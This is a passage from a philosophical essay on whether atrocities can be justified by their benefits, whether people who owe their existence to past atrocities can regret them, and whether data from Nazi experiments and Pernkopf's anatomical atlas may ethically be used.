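In one case, persecution itself led to a benefit that economists have measured. In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics and political opponents from German universities, and many of them left for the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied what the chemists among them contributed to American science. They chose chemistry because chemists patent many of their discoveries, whereas much research in physics was secret (*Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says*, 2014).

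Researchers compared patents by American inventors in the fields of German-Jewish émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists who had not come to America. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields after 1933, and NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it stayed high into the 1950s.

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, the economists looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and found a substantial increase there too. That increase is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss according to what American industry would need.

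The 31 per cent figure applies to particular fields, not to American invention as a whole. The émigrés increased invention in those fields mainly by attracting new researchers, some of whom would otherwise have invented something else. The émigrés would also have gone on doing chemistry if the Nazis had left them in their posts, so Germany lost part of what America gained.

Fabian Waldinger measured that loss separately in "Bombs, Brains, and Science" (2016), which compared science departments in Germany and Austria that had lost staff to the dismissals with departments that had lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ, and the reduction lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the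 department later recovered. In an earlier study, Waldinger had found that doctoral students in mathematics had less successful careers when their departments lost good professors.

We can't subtract Germany's losses from America's gains, because Waldinger measured the losses in scientific publications and the gains in patents. But the United States could have gotten its benefit in a much better way, if its universities had offered these chemists jobs. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, the economists' own summary for the Cato Institute, describes how consuls obstructed the chemists' visas and how antisemitism kept them out of university posts once they arrived. With a more generous policy, America would have gained more from the same persecution, or gained something without any persecution.

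The benefit also came entirely from chemists who escaped. Had the Nazis murdered them in 1933 instead of dismissing them, there would have been no rise in patents. So crediting the dismissals with helping American industry gives no reason to credit the Holocaust, which killed other scientists who had not managed to leave.

### If the atrocity had been necessary

These estimates vary in reliability. Donaldson could compare hundreds of districts, and Moser and her co-authors could compare many fields of chemistry. There was only one Soviet Union, so economists have to use a model or other countries to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Neufeld's estimate of a decade rests on his knowledge of the period. Larger claims about a regime usually leave researchers with less to compare. Even the best studies miss anything that affected every district or field at once, which includes most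 of what people want to know about an empire.

On current evidence, none of the real benefits clearly required the killing. Soviet industrialisation comes closest, and the answer there depends partly on an assumption about productivity. That should worry anyone whose only objection to Stalin is that he was unnecessary. If economists with a better model found that the Soviet Union could not have industrialised without the famine, that person would have to start revising their verdict on the famine.

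Consequentialists would say that building the canal was right if the regime had no other way to build it and could reasonably expect it to save more lives than it took, after counting every other harm. Hobsbawm said much the same about the radiant tomorrow that communism promised. Nietzsche would accept slavery for the sake of art, since he thought a high culture required it.

Threshold deontologists and McMahan also say necessity could change the verdict, but only when an atrocity prevents far more harm than it causes. For them, it was wrong to build the canal even if there was no other way to build it. Walzer would permit a leader to do what was necessary to save a whole community, but would insist that the leader had still done something terrible.

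Kant would say that an atrocity is not justified even if the benefit required it, because the prisoners were still used merely as a means. Rawls rejects this kind of justification for slavery for the sake of art, and Nozick rejects it in general, though he leaves open what to do in a catastrophe.

People who judge by intention and character think necessity affects blame only if the wrongdoers knew about it and acted for that reason. On this view, the SS officers who ran Dora would be no less to blame even if nobody could have reached the Moon without their prisoners' labor.

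## Whether people who exist because of an atrocity can regret it

Roads and rockets might have been built without mass murder, but many particular people would not have been born without it. A woman born in Warsaw in 1950 would almost certainly not exist if Germany had never invaded Poland, even if her parents had grown up on the same street and always meant to marry. Each person develops from one egg and one of millions of sperm cells, so if her parents had conceived a week earlier or later, they would very probably have had a different child.

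Even a few seconds' delay can change which child a couple conceives, as in Greaves's example of the old lady crossing the road. A war disrupts whole countries and also changes who meets whom. In *Love and the Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (2006) uses his own family as an example. His grandfather was an army chaplain in France during the First World War, and a mustard gas attack damaged his lungs so badly that he later had to give up preaching. He took an editing job in Philadelphia, where Adams's mother grew up and met Adams's father. Adams concludes that without the war he would almost certainly never have been born.

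These changes multiply over the generations. Kahane writes in *History and Persons* that without the Black Death, almost nobody born after 1353 would have existed. By the same reasoning, almost everyone alive today owes their existence to the Atlantic slave trade, and most people probably owe it to the Second World War. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "non-identity problem" to the moral difficulties this dependence creates.

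Kahane argues that regret has to concern realistic alternatives, which rules out the barely conceivable one in which the same sperm met the same egg in a peaceful Europe. We can sensibly regret that the plots to assassinate Hitler failed, but it would be childish to regret that the Allies never kidnapped him and replaced him with Charlie Chaplin, who could then have ended the war.

### The argument against regret

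Suppose a woman's grandparents met on one of the canal's grain barges. If the regime had spared the 20,000 prisoners, they would have gone home, married and taken jobs, and the lives of everyone around them would have gone differently. Her grandparents might never have met, and they would hardly have had the same children. She might reason as follows:

1. All things considered, I am glad that I exist. I would not swap the actual history for one without me.
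2. If the prisoners had not been worked to death, I would not have existed.
3. If I do not wish something away, all things considered, I cannot consistently wish away anything that it depended on.
4. So I cannot, all things considered, wish that the prisoners had lived.

To wish something away all things considered is to wish it had not happened, taking into account everything that depended on it. A man can hate the memory of a painful operation without wishing the operation away in this sense, because it saved his life. According to the argument, the bargeman's granddaughter can likewise grieve for the prisoners, but she cannot prefer the history in which they survived.

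The argument also doesn't stop her from condemning the commander, since she can judge that he did wrong regardless of what she wishes had happened. But her condemnation would sound rather hollow if she also had to admit that, on the whole, she doesn't wish events had gone differently. Most people alive today would have to make the same admission about the Holocaust.

### Adams on love and regret

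In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) asks whether God has wronged people by allowing evils that happened before they were born. He borrows a reply from Leibniz, who imagined a man angry with his father for marrying a woman of lower birth. The man forgets that if his father had married someone else, he would not have been born. Adams argues that if our lives are worth living, God cannot have wronged us by allowing evils that had to happen for us to exist.

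Adams sees that this creates a problem for atheists too. It would be callous to let gladness about our own lives erase our sorrow and outrage at the past. But he thinks that if a man were not at all glad that his wife existed, his attitude to her would be at best a borderline case of love. So Adams concludes that we need some kind of ambivalence.

Adams extended the point to people who would have existed anyway. His example is the American writer Helen Keller, who was left deaf and blind by an illness at 19 months. Her friendships, skills and projects all grew out of a life without sight or hearing, so he doubts that she had reason, as an adult, to wish for her own sake that she had never fallen ill. The same could be true of a refugee who fled Vienna as a girl in 1938 and later married in London. She would have existed without the Nazis, but her children and most of what she now cares about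 would not.

The philosopher James Woodward had objected to a simpler version of step 3, which said that someone who does not regret a thing should not regret what it depended on. He imagined a man who assaults someone and then, to make amends, nurses the victim back to health. The nursing depended on the assault, yet the man should regret only the assault. Adams replies that the man is glad he nursed his victim only given that the assault had happened, and would prefer a history in which he had done neither. Adams therefore limited the principle to all-things-considered wishes, as in step 3, and regards that version as a condition of consistency.

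He therefore concludes that he should not, all things considered, wish the First World War away. He admits that this is hard to accept and may sound monstrous. But he asks for whose sake we would wish it away. If we do so for the soldiers who died, we cannot also wish away all the older catastrophes, because without those the soldiers would never have been born. And once we start wishing away evils along with everything that depended on them, he does not see where we would stop.

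He prefers to regret each evil intensely while welcoming the whole history that includes it. But he suspects that only a religious hope about how history will turn out could justify being glad of the whole, which leaves the puzzle unsolved for readers without that hope.

### Smilansky's answer and Johnson's reply

In *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?* (2013), Saul Smilansky describes history as a "package deal" in which we can prefer the history that contains both the Holocaust and ourselves, or one that contains neither. He thinks morality requires us to prefer the history without the Holocaust, and so to regret, all things considered, the history that includes us. He does not say that anyone's existence is bad in itself.

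Smilansky calls the preference for keeping the Holocaust in order to have been born "hideous". Kahane agrees, and does not find the choice difficult. Someone with this preference treats all of history as leading up to his own birth, and the victims as collateral damage.

In a later paper, Smilansky makes the same point about people who wish others had never been born. A man who wishes there had never been any immigrants, for example, is almost certainly wishing for a history in which he would not have been born either.

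Sean Johnson, in *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, accepts that we should regret the Holocaust but denies that we must therefore regret our own existence. To regret something, on the account he takes from Smilansky, is to prefer that it had not happened. Johnson understands this as preferring the most similar history in which it did not happen. He compares four possible histories:

| History | Similarity to what happened | How good it is |
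|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust happens and I exist | This is what happened | Third |
| The Holocaust happens and I do not exist | Most similar | Worst |
| No Holocaust, and I do not exist | Less similar | Second |
| No Holocaust, and I exist | Least similar | Best |

The most similar history without the Holocaust does not contain me, but it is better than what happened, so I should regret the Holocaust. In the most similar history without me, however, the Holocaust still happens and, say, my parents go to bed early one night. That history is no better than what happened, so I need not regret that I exist.

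Johnson's logic is sound, but it is compatible with most of Smilansky's view. Johnson ranks a history with neither the Holocaust nor oneself above the actual one, so if he had to choose between Smilansky's two packages, he would choose the same one as Smilansky. They disagree about whether that choice amounts to regretting one's existence, which is largely a question about what "regret" means.

His reply does show that step 3 is ambiguous. If wishing something away means preferring the most similar history without it, step 3 is false, and the bargeman's granddaughter can wish that the prisoners had lived without wishing that she had never been born. On Adams's stronger reading, if she does not wish herself away, she does not wish away anything her existence required. That makes step 3 true almost by definition, but it also makes step 1 a much bigger claim, because being glad that she exists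 would mean accepting all of those things.

### Whether gladness has to be unconditional

The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks people who love their lives are committed to that bigger claim. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he describes his 2013 book as being about attitudes toward things we can no longer affect. One of his main examples is a girl who decides to have a baby when she is much too young. Her decision is a bad one, but years later she loves her child and cannot wish she had waited.

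According to a review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallace holds that when we look back, we are committed to affirming all the past conditions that shaped our standpoint. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. It can commit us to affirming things that are "objectively lamentable".

R. Jay Wallace allows that some gladness is conditional, so people can admire firefighters for a rescue without affirming the fire. But he thinks the young mother's love is different, because in affirming her child she also affirms her decision to conceive. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, called it "interesting, careful and occasionally outrageous".

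Nietzsche held a more sweeping version of this view. He thought anyone who wanted to relive a single moment of joy was committed to reliving everything that led up to it. Peter Atterton, a philosophy professor quoted in The Dish's *The Right To Be?*, used to find this comforting when he thought about the bad parts of his own life. Then he realised he would also have to say yes to what other people had suffered, and he asked who could in good conscience say yes to the Holocaust or slavery.

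Wallace's argument depends on treating affirmation as something like an intention. Someone who intends to fly to Rome must be willing to get to the airport, but someone who only wishes she were in Rome need not be. According to *Can We Intend the Past?*, Wallace thinks love similarly involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever its object's existence required, including wrongs that nobody should be willing to bring about.

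The comparison seems weak. A traveller has to be willing to go to the airport because otherwise she will not reach Rome, but a father can go on loving a daughter who was born because of a war without being willing to start one, since she is already there. He would probably refuse to press a button that undid both the war and his daughter, but that may be because pressing it would feel like killing her. His refusal does not show that he is glad the war happened.

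Kahane says he does not affirm his own life in the way Wallace describes. He thinks our gladness can be conditional, like that of Woodward's repentant attacker. Someone can be glad that, given the Holocaust, the accidents that followed led to her birth, and still wish without reservation that the Holocaust had never happened.

Adams fears that conditional gladness is too grudging for love. In his view, a woman who is glad to have her husband only given that a terrible past happened is making the best of a bad bargain. But adoption suggests otherwise. A couple who adopt a girl orphaned by a war can love her as much as any parents love a child, and they should wish that her first parents had lived, even though they would then never have met her. Adams could answer that the girl still exists in the history they wish for, and is happier there. The example therefore shows that people can love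 someone while wishing away the event that brought her into their lives, but it doesn't quite show that they can do so when the event brought her into existence.

The dispute is therefore mainly about step 1. Hardly anyone doubts that our existence depended on past atrocities, and step 3 is difficult to deny on Adams's reading. Adams and Wallace think that love makes us glad that people exist in a way that makes it hard to wish away the causes of their existence, whereas Smilansky and Kahane think we can give up that kind of gladness. Kahane's position is more plausible, because people can accept it while giving up very little. The bargeman's granddaughter can enjoy her life and love her children exactly as before, and gives up only the claim that their existence was worth the prisoners' deaths.

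### Two ways to wish that history had gone better

Even if she wishes the prisoners had lived, it is unclear what makes that history better. Kahane distinguishes two ways of comparing histories. On the impersonal view, the better history contains more well-being, whoever has it. On the person-centred view, the comparison depends on how things go for the people who actually lived.

Kahane illustrates the difference with three numbers for the quality of lives. People in some period lived through a tragedy, and their lives rate 1. If the same people had avoided the tragedy, their lives would have rated 7. If different people had been born instead, their lives would have rated 12. On the impersonal view, the outcome rated 12 is best. Kahane prefers the one rated 7, because it is better for the people who suffered. When we think about an African woman who died enslaved on a Jamaican plantation,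 we wish that she had lived free and died of old age. A history in which she was never born and somebody happier took her place would not satisfy that wish.

The impersonal view also has strange results. Without the Black Death there would have been no First World War as we know it, and without the First World War no Holocaust. Other disasters might have replaced them, but some realistic history without the Black Death would probably have gone better overall than ours. So someone who wants the best history should wish for earlier and earlier changes. Kahane extends this reasoning back past the massacres of the Stone Age to the suffering of animals during evolution. A more peaceful species might have evolved instead of us, so the impersonal view seems to imply that we should wish humanity had never existed. Kahane compares this to curing a headache with a guillotine, since the Holocaust's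 victims, whose suffering prompted the regret, would never have existed either.

Someone who takes the impersonal view can even prefer that an atrocity had been worse. Kahane imagines, purely as an illustration, a history in which the Nazis did better on the eastern front and millions more people died, but the Soviet Union collapsed and a more peaceful age followed Germany's defeat. On the impersonal view, that history might be better than ours, although it would have been a nightmare for most people alive at the time.

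The person-centred view answers Adams's question about where to stop. We wish for the sake of particular people, so we have to leave in place whatever came before their birth. Someone who wishes that Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914 wishes it for the soldiers who died in the trenches, and does not have to wish away the Black Death too. Preventing the Black Death would have helped people alive in the 1340s but nobody born centuries later, and preventing the First World War would have come too late for the plague's victims. A rather bleak consequence is that no realistic history would have been much better for all these people.

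The simplest person-centred view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lived, gives badly wrong answers. Suppose each dead prisoner lost 40 years of life, or 800,000 years in all, and that a century later the country has ten million people who would not exist if the regime had spared the prisoners. If they live for 70 years each, they have 700 million years of life in total. On this view, we should be glad the prisoners died. Kahane notes that the same reasoning would favour keeping the Second World War in history for the sake of the seven billion people alive when he was writing, and he rejects this reasoning as deeply wrong.

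Another problem with the sum is that almost everything else would deserve the same credit as the atrocity. A thunderstorm that kept people indoors in 1750 was just as necessary to the existence of everyone alive now, and so was every harvest, shipwreck and wedding of that year. If the country's ten million people count in favour of the canal deaths, they count equally in favour of the thunderstorm, and nobody would think better of the commander for pointing out that these people exist because of the deaths.

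Kahane would give much more weight to sparing the worst-off people than to preserving the good lives of those who came later. He adds that we have some impersonal reason not to wish for a history that would fill the world with miserable strangers, even if it were slightly better for people who really lived. He admits that this is only a sketch of a theory.

Smilansky (2020), in *The Moral Evaluation of Past Tragedies*, is less hopeful. He says morality would clearly seem to support the preference that the victims of slavery and the Holocaust had lived free and peaceful lives, but argues that no common kind of moral evaluation, whether personal, impersonal or other, appears to support it. The canal example shows how this could happen, since the simple person-centred sum favours the people who exist because of the deaths, and the impersonal view depends on centuries of alternative history that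 nobody can know.

If Smilansky is right, these ways of adding up value have a serious gap, but that does not make the preference doubtful. Most people are far more certain that the prisoners should have lived than of any theory about how to compare whole histories. A deontologist can also explain part of that certainty without comparing histories, since each prisoner had a claim not to be worked to death and the commander violated it.

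### Why later gladness does not justify

Even if Adams is right that the bargeman's granddaughter cannot wish the deaths away, a defender of the regime could not infer from this that she has given her approval. The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman has explained why, though her examples come from family life.

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad about later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between going to the cinema and working on a paper. She knew she would be glad the next day if she had worked, so she reasonably concluded that she should work. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that if she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did not wait. She would be badly mistaken to conclude from this that she should have a baby now.

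Both arguments seem to rely on the principle that if someone knows she will later reasonably prefer something, and she will be no worse informed or worse at judging then, she should prefer it now. Harman thinks this principle is false, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child, but the girl does not yet have a child to love, so she lacks that reason.

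The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love whichever child she had in her twenties. Her predicted gladness therefore does not show which choice is better. Asking which choice would make her more glad would not help either. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She ought to stop at four, even though she would love a fifth child and be far more glad of having it than of having stopped.

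Gladness about the cinema decision was good evidence that working was the better choice, because that was the reason for it. But when people are glad of a choice because they love someone it brought into existence, their gladness is not good evidence that the choice was better, since they would love that person whether or not it was.

The commander is in the girl's position, except that he is planning a crime. He can predict that many people will one day be glad of lives that began because of the canal. But if he spared the prisoners, different people would be born, including grandchildren of the prisoners, and they would be just as glad of their lives. He has no reason to favour the people who will exist if he kills, and the men he would have to kill are already alive.

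Later gladness does not change the moral verdict on an act either. Harman thinks a mother can be right to be glad that she had her child at fourteen and still recognise that she should have waited. Even Wallace, who gives great weight to our ties to the past, allows that we may be unable to regret something and still believe that it was unjustified. So the granddaughter's attachments may leave her unable to wish that the canal deaths had not happened, but this does not lessen the wrong done to the prisoners or the commander's blame for it.

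### What descendants of enslaved people have written

A few descendants of enslaved people have written candidly about this. In her 1928 essay "How It Feels to Be Colored Me", the American novelist and anthropologist Zora Neale Hurston complained that someone was always reminding her that she was the granddaughter of slaves, and said that this did not depress her. "Slavery is the price I paid for civilization," she wrote, adding that "the choice was not with me". She called her life an adventure "worth all that I have paid through my ancestors for it".

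Hurston, writing in a country that still had segregation laws, was refusing to let other people pity her. She wasn't excusing the slave-owners. She had already begun interviewing Cudjo Lewis, whom slave traders had brought from West Africa to Alabama in 1860 and who still grieved for the home he had lost. Lewis could wish he had never been enslaved without wishing he had never existed, because he was born before his enslavement, whereas Hurston would never have been born without slavery.

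Keith Richburg, a black American journalist, covered Africa for *The Washington Post* in the early 1990s. In *Out of America* (1997), he describes watching the bodies of victims of the Rwandan genocide float down a river. He imagines the ancestor whom slavers shipped across the Atlantic in chains, and writes, "Thank God my ancestor got out, because, now, I am not one of them." He knows this might sound as if he is justifying slavery, which he calls a terrible crime in the same passage.

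Richburg's relief is understandable, but it rests on a faulty comparison. If the slavers had left his ancestor alone, neither Richburg nor most of the Africans he was writing about would have existed. He can be grateful that he was born in Detroit and not in a war zone, but he can't credit the slave trade with rescuing him from a life in Africa that he would never have had. His ancestor did exist before being enslaved, but the slave trade did not rescue that person from anything.

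Booker T. Washington, who was born into slavery in Virginia, claimed more broadly in *Up from Slavery* (1901) that black Americans were in a stronger and more hopeful condition than an equal number of black people anywhere else in the world. He said he wrote this "not to justify slavery", which he condemned because Americans had established it "for selfish and financial reasons, and not from a missionary motive". One can doubt his comparison, which he made when lynching was common in the South, and still accept his point that a good result would earn the slave-owners no credit.

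The same dependence also raises a question about resentment. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Nonidentity Problem*, Smilansky looks at Jewish history and finds reasons to be sceptical of the indignation and resentment people often feel about past wrongs to their own group. If Adams is right that evils we needed in order to exist cannot have wronged us, Hurston could complain on her ancestors' behalf that slavers had captured them, but not on her own. She could still complain on her own behalf about segregation, which continued throughout her life.

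Descendants are similarly limited in what they can accept. Ivan Karamazov said that a mother may forgive her own suffering but not her son's, and a granddaughter has no better right to forgive her grandparents' suffering. Hurston came close to saying this when she wrote that she had paid "through my ancestors". Her ancestors were the ones who suffered, and nobody had asked them whether her life was worth it.

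## Whether using the results implies approval

A doctor can usually choose whether to use a murderer's findings, unlike Hurston, who could not choose whether slavery would be among the causes of her birth. Some critics think a doctor who uses the findings cannot wholeheartedly condemn the murderer. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the act was wrong, whether its result is valuable, and whether anyone may use the result now.

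Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, imagines a doctor who cuts out a dying man's healthy heart while the man is still alive. Another patient will die without a transplant, and Cohen thinks surgeons should give that patient the heart. Someone who agrees can say, without contradicting herself, that the doctor murdered a man, that the heart works, and that the patient may have it.

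Using a result can be wrong, but only because of something about the use. If the surgeons had told the doctor a week earlier that they would take any heart he could find, they would share his guilt. If they wanted the heart for a museum, most people would tell them to bury it.

### Condoning, rewarding and encouraging

People often condemn a wrong and still benefit from it. A detective who reads a killer's diary to find out where he buried his victims benefits from his careful notes, and nobody thinks she approves of him. Still, the most common complaint is that using a result condones the way people got it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* (1988), the Yale physician Jay Katz doubted that anyone could "simultaneously repudiate and benefit from evil".

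Cohen gives a more disturbing example, a man who showers with soap made from the bodies of murdered Jews. (Historians reject the old story that the Nazis mass-produced such soap.) The man says that he condemns the Nazis, that he is harming nobody and that the soap cleans perfectly well. Something is still badly wrong with him, probably because he has shown that the victims matter less to him than the small trouble of buying another bar. The surgeons who use the murdered man's heart show no such disregard, because their patient would die without it. The attitude that a use expresses seems to depend heavily on what the user would lose by refusing.

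Using the results might also reward the wrongdoers. Scientists value being cited, so citing a murderer's report gives him some professional credit. This matters a great deal if he is alive and can bargain, but hardly at all if he is dead and the citation leaves out his name. After the Second World War, the United States gave members of Unit 731 immunity in return for data from germ warfare experiments in which the Japanese army unit had killed prisoners in China. The deal would have been wrong even if the data had been excellent, because it let the killers escape trial.

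The Harvard physician Henry Beecher compared unethically obtained data to illegally obtained police evidence, which American courts often refuse to hear. Excluding the evidence may lose a particular case, but he thought publishing unethical data would do medicine as a whole a larger moral harm. His comparison works best for researchers who need journals to accept their work, because they have less reason to do unethical research if they know they cannot publish it. In 2019 several journals retracted Chinese transplant studies because the researchers had not shown that the organs came from willing donors rather than executed prisoners.

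The argument that a boycott deters abuse works less well for Nazi doctors, who mainly served the armed forces and would have experimented on prisoners regardless of what American journals did forty years later. Sigmund Rascher, who ran many of the experiments at Dachau, however, wanted an academic career and tried to qualify at several German universities with a thesis based on secret work. If those universities had all refused to consider it, they might have discouraged others. The SS shot Rascher in 1945, so a boycott that began in the 1980s could not have deterred him.

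### The Dachau freezing experiments

German pilots who came down in the North Sea were dying of cold, sometimes after being rescued. The air force wanted to know how long they could survive and how to revive them. From August 1942, doctors at Dachau put prisoners, some naked and some in flying suits, into tanks of water at roughly 2 to 12°C. They left others outside in freezing weather for hours. They recorded the prisoners' temperatures, heartbeats and blood chemistry, then tried to warm some of them with hot baths, blankets, heated sleeping bags or the bodies of women they forced to lie beside them.

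Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, gives the usual figures of 300 to 400 prisoners, about 80 of whom died, but the true number of deaths is uncertain. Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, notes that an American army report counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, while one of Rascher's assistants spoke of 280 to 300 prisoners and 80 to 90 deaths.

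In a letter that Pozos quotes, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, complained that "Christian medical circles" would let a young German airman risk his life but objected to the experiments because they thought a criminal's life too sacred. Saving German airmen was therefore the purpose of the killing, and only the benefit to other people, such as a fisherman who falls into Lake Superior, would be a byproduct.

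The doctors' main finding was that a hot bath revived people best, at a time when many physicians still recommended warming them slowly. Leo Alexander, the American army doctor who studied Rascher's papers in 1945, wrote that the final report met "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation". According to PBS's *Holocaust on Trial*, he later decided the results were unreliable.

The German physician Georg Weltz had already found that rapid warming worked best in guinea pigs, and a Russian scientist had reported the same thing in 1894, so nobody needed to kill prisoners to learn about hot baths. Pozos thinks that most of the human results had already appeared in animals, and that the researchers could have learned most of the same things by cooling volunteers by two or three degrees.

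### Pozos and Berger on the data

Robert Pozos ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota in Duluth. He had put hundreds of volunteers into icy water but never let their temperatures fall by more than 2°C. The Dachau doctors had cooled people to about 26.5°C, more than ten degrees below normal. In 1988, when about 1,000 Americans a year were dying of exposure, Pozos wanted to analyse the Dachau results and asked publicly whether he should.

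The Los Angeles Times reported that at least 45 research articles since the war had drawn on or cited data from Nazi experiments, mostly about hypothermia. John Hayward, a Canadian biologist, used Rascher's figures on how fast people cool to estimate how long survival suits would protect fishermen. He disliked using the data, but said "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world".

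In *Nazi Science*, the American surgeon and Holocaust survivor Robert Berger (1990) argued that the debate had started in the wrong place, because the experiments were too badly designed and reported for anyone to rely on. The report omitted basic facts about the prisoners, such as their ages and how well fed they were. The figures also conflicted. For example, Cohen notes that Rascher told Himmler the cold took between 53 and 100 minutes to kill a prisoner, but his own laboratory notes gave times from 80 minutes to five or six hours. Rascher was also a practised liar who had helped pass off another woman's child as his wife's. Berger concluded that the data could not advance science or save lives.

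Pozos replies that Rascher worked with two trained physiologists, Ernst Holzlöhner and Erich Finke, until October 1942, and that Holzlöhner was the main author of the report. The results for prisoners who survived also fell within the range of American data on airmen rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers confirmed that lying next to a cold person is a poor way to warm them, and that moderate drinking does not change how fast people cool.

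This is a fair defence of some of the results, but doctors no longer need those from Dachau because ethical research has supplied them. The data unique to Dachau concern temperatures that no volunteer can safely reach, so nobody can check them. The accuracy of some results gives some reason to trust the others, but not much if the records were also falsified.

The errors could be dangerous too. Pozos notes that emaciated prisoners cooled faster than others. An engineer who designed a survival suit from their cooling rates would probably make it warmer than necessary, which is harmless. But if a coastguard used the same figures to decide when to stop searching, it might abandon people who were still alive.

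Berger seems to have been right about most of what matters for rescuers. But his argument doesn't settle the moral question, since other unethically obtained data may be sound. Lynn Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, warns that calling the data useless is a tempting way to avoid the question. Someone who condemned the Dachau doctors only for bad science would have no grounds for condemning them if better records showed that the science was sound.

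### Caplan in 1988 and 2021

Pozos had taken his question to Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the same university. Caplan, whose father had helped liberate Dachau, answered in a newspaper column in 1988. "The prevention of a death outweighs the protection of a memory," he wrote. He would let scientists use the data only if they explained where it came from and condemned how the Nazis got it. He also wanted the data to be hard to find and the Nazi scientists not to be credited by name.

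In 2021 he said that thirty years earlier he had thought using such information was justifiable if there was no other way to save lives or prevent disability or intense suffering. He did not renounce that view, but he worried more that once a result enters the general body of medical knowledge, doctors forget the crime that produced it. He wanted teachers and authors to keep describing that history. He also rejected national security as a reason for using such information.

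His later concern is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to make the data hard to find. If the danger is that people will forget where a result came from, printing the whole history beside it is safer. Katz, who opposed all scientific use, also wanted the experiments republished in full so that nobody could deny them. Someone can therefore refuse to use the data and still want the crime remembered, while using the data can help people forget it.

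Pozos became more doubtful. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research* he still defends much of the science but concludes that nobody should use the data as a scientific benchmark, because doing so would imply that the dead were merely "physiological entities". That is not true of every use. The surgeons in Cohen's example do not think of the murdered man as a supply of organs. Similarly, a doctor who looks up a temperature to save a drowning child need not think of the dead prisoners as mere physiological entities, although a doctor who never wondered where the figure came from might.

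### Whether use gives the deaths a meaning

Some people go further than Caplan and think using the results is good for the victims. Lucien Ballin, who helped find the Dachau papers in 1945, said that since the suffering was over, the world should "let someone benefit from all the pain". A former air force physiologist who had seen the papers said he and his colleagues had used them to make amends for the victims' sacrifices. Others have said that saving lives would give the deaths a purpose.

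Survivors disagree about this. One former Dachau prisoner wrote that two of his friends had gone through Rascher's procedures and that he saw no reason not to use the results. PBS's *Twins* notes that some survivors of Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz also want doctors to use what he recorded.

Others strongly oppose using the data, and PBS prints several of their statements. Sara Seiler Vigorito was three when she arrived at Auschwitz, and her twin sister died from Mengele's injections. She thought a scientist who reused the data aligned himself with the Nazi doctors' values. Gisela Konopka, who had survived a concentration camp, wanted the data "thrown to the winds and forgotten". Eva Mozes Kor, another of Mengele's twins, suggested giving the surviving twins copies of their own records, shredding the records of the dead and displaying the shreds in a transparent monument.

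Kor's proposal reflects the fact that a survivor can decide what doctors may do with measurements of her own body but can't decide for the woman who died in the next bed. That woman might have been pleased to help a drowning child, or she might have hated the idea. The Dachau survivor's permission and Vigorito's refusal are therefore both evidence of what some victims would have wanted.

The claim that using the results gives the victims' deaths meaning is weaker than the argument that using them saves lives. Parents who start a charity after a drunk driver kills their daughter decide what her death will mean in their own lives, but a researcher who tells a prisoner's family that the prisoner did not die in vain decides this for them. The researcher also comes uncomfortably close to Himmler's view that these lives were worth something only because of the results.

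It would also be strange if the meaning of someone's death depended on the quality of Rascher's notes. If Berger is right that the data are worthless, the prisoners lost nothing more when he published his article in 1990. A doctor who uses a sound result can say that it may save her patient without claiming that it has done something for the dead. The British chief rabbi Immanuel Jakobovits thought that using the data gave the deaths no meaning and dishonoured the victims further. One can accept the first claim without the second.

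### Pernkopf's atlas

Eduard Pernkopf began publishing an anatomical atlas in Vienna in 1937. Surgeons can check its paintings against real bodies, so the objection that it is bad science can't settle whether they should use it. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who became dean of the city's medical school in 1938 and oversaw the removal of his Jewish colleagues. One of the atlas's illustrators worked a swastika into his own signature, which was airbrushed out of a later edition.

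*Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Yee, Zubovic and colleagues, 2019) summarises the findings of the University of Vienna's investigation. Pernkopf's institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 people executed under Nazi rule, eight of them of Jewish origin. More than half of Vienna's executions were for political reasons. Of the atlas's 791 illustrations, 41 definitely show these victims. The investigators could not trace the bodies in about 350 others painted between 1938 and 1945, and the rest date from before or after those years.

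The Nazi courts did not execute anyone to provide Pernkopf with models, so the atlas is a byproduct in the strict sense and is less closely connected to the killing than the Dachau results are. But its readers see pictures of the victims instead of the numbers found in the Dachau report.

The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994. According to *Body of evidence*, the university sent libraries a letter about the atlas's history in 1997 and let each library decide what to do with its copies. Some surgeons still use the atlas. Yee and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman who was considering amputation because of her pain after several knee operations. Her surgeon, Susan Mackinnon, had operated for 30 years but could not find the nerve she needed to free. She consulted the atlas and finished the operation. In the BBC's *Eduard Pernkopf*, Mackinnon said she thought her patient would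 expect her to use whatever would help most.

*Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas* (Yee, Coombs and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey that 182 people answered, about a quarter of those invited. Thirteen per cent were using the atlas. After reading about its origin, 69 per cent were comfortable with using it, 15 per cent were uncomfortable and 17 per cent were undecided.

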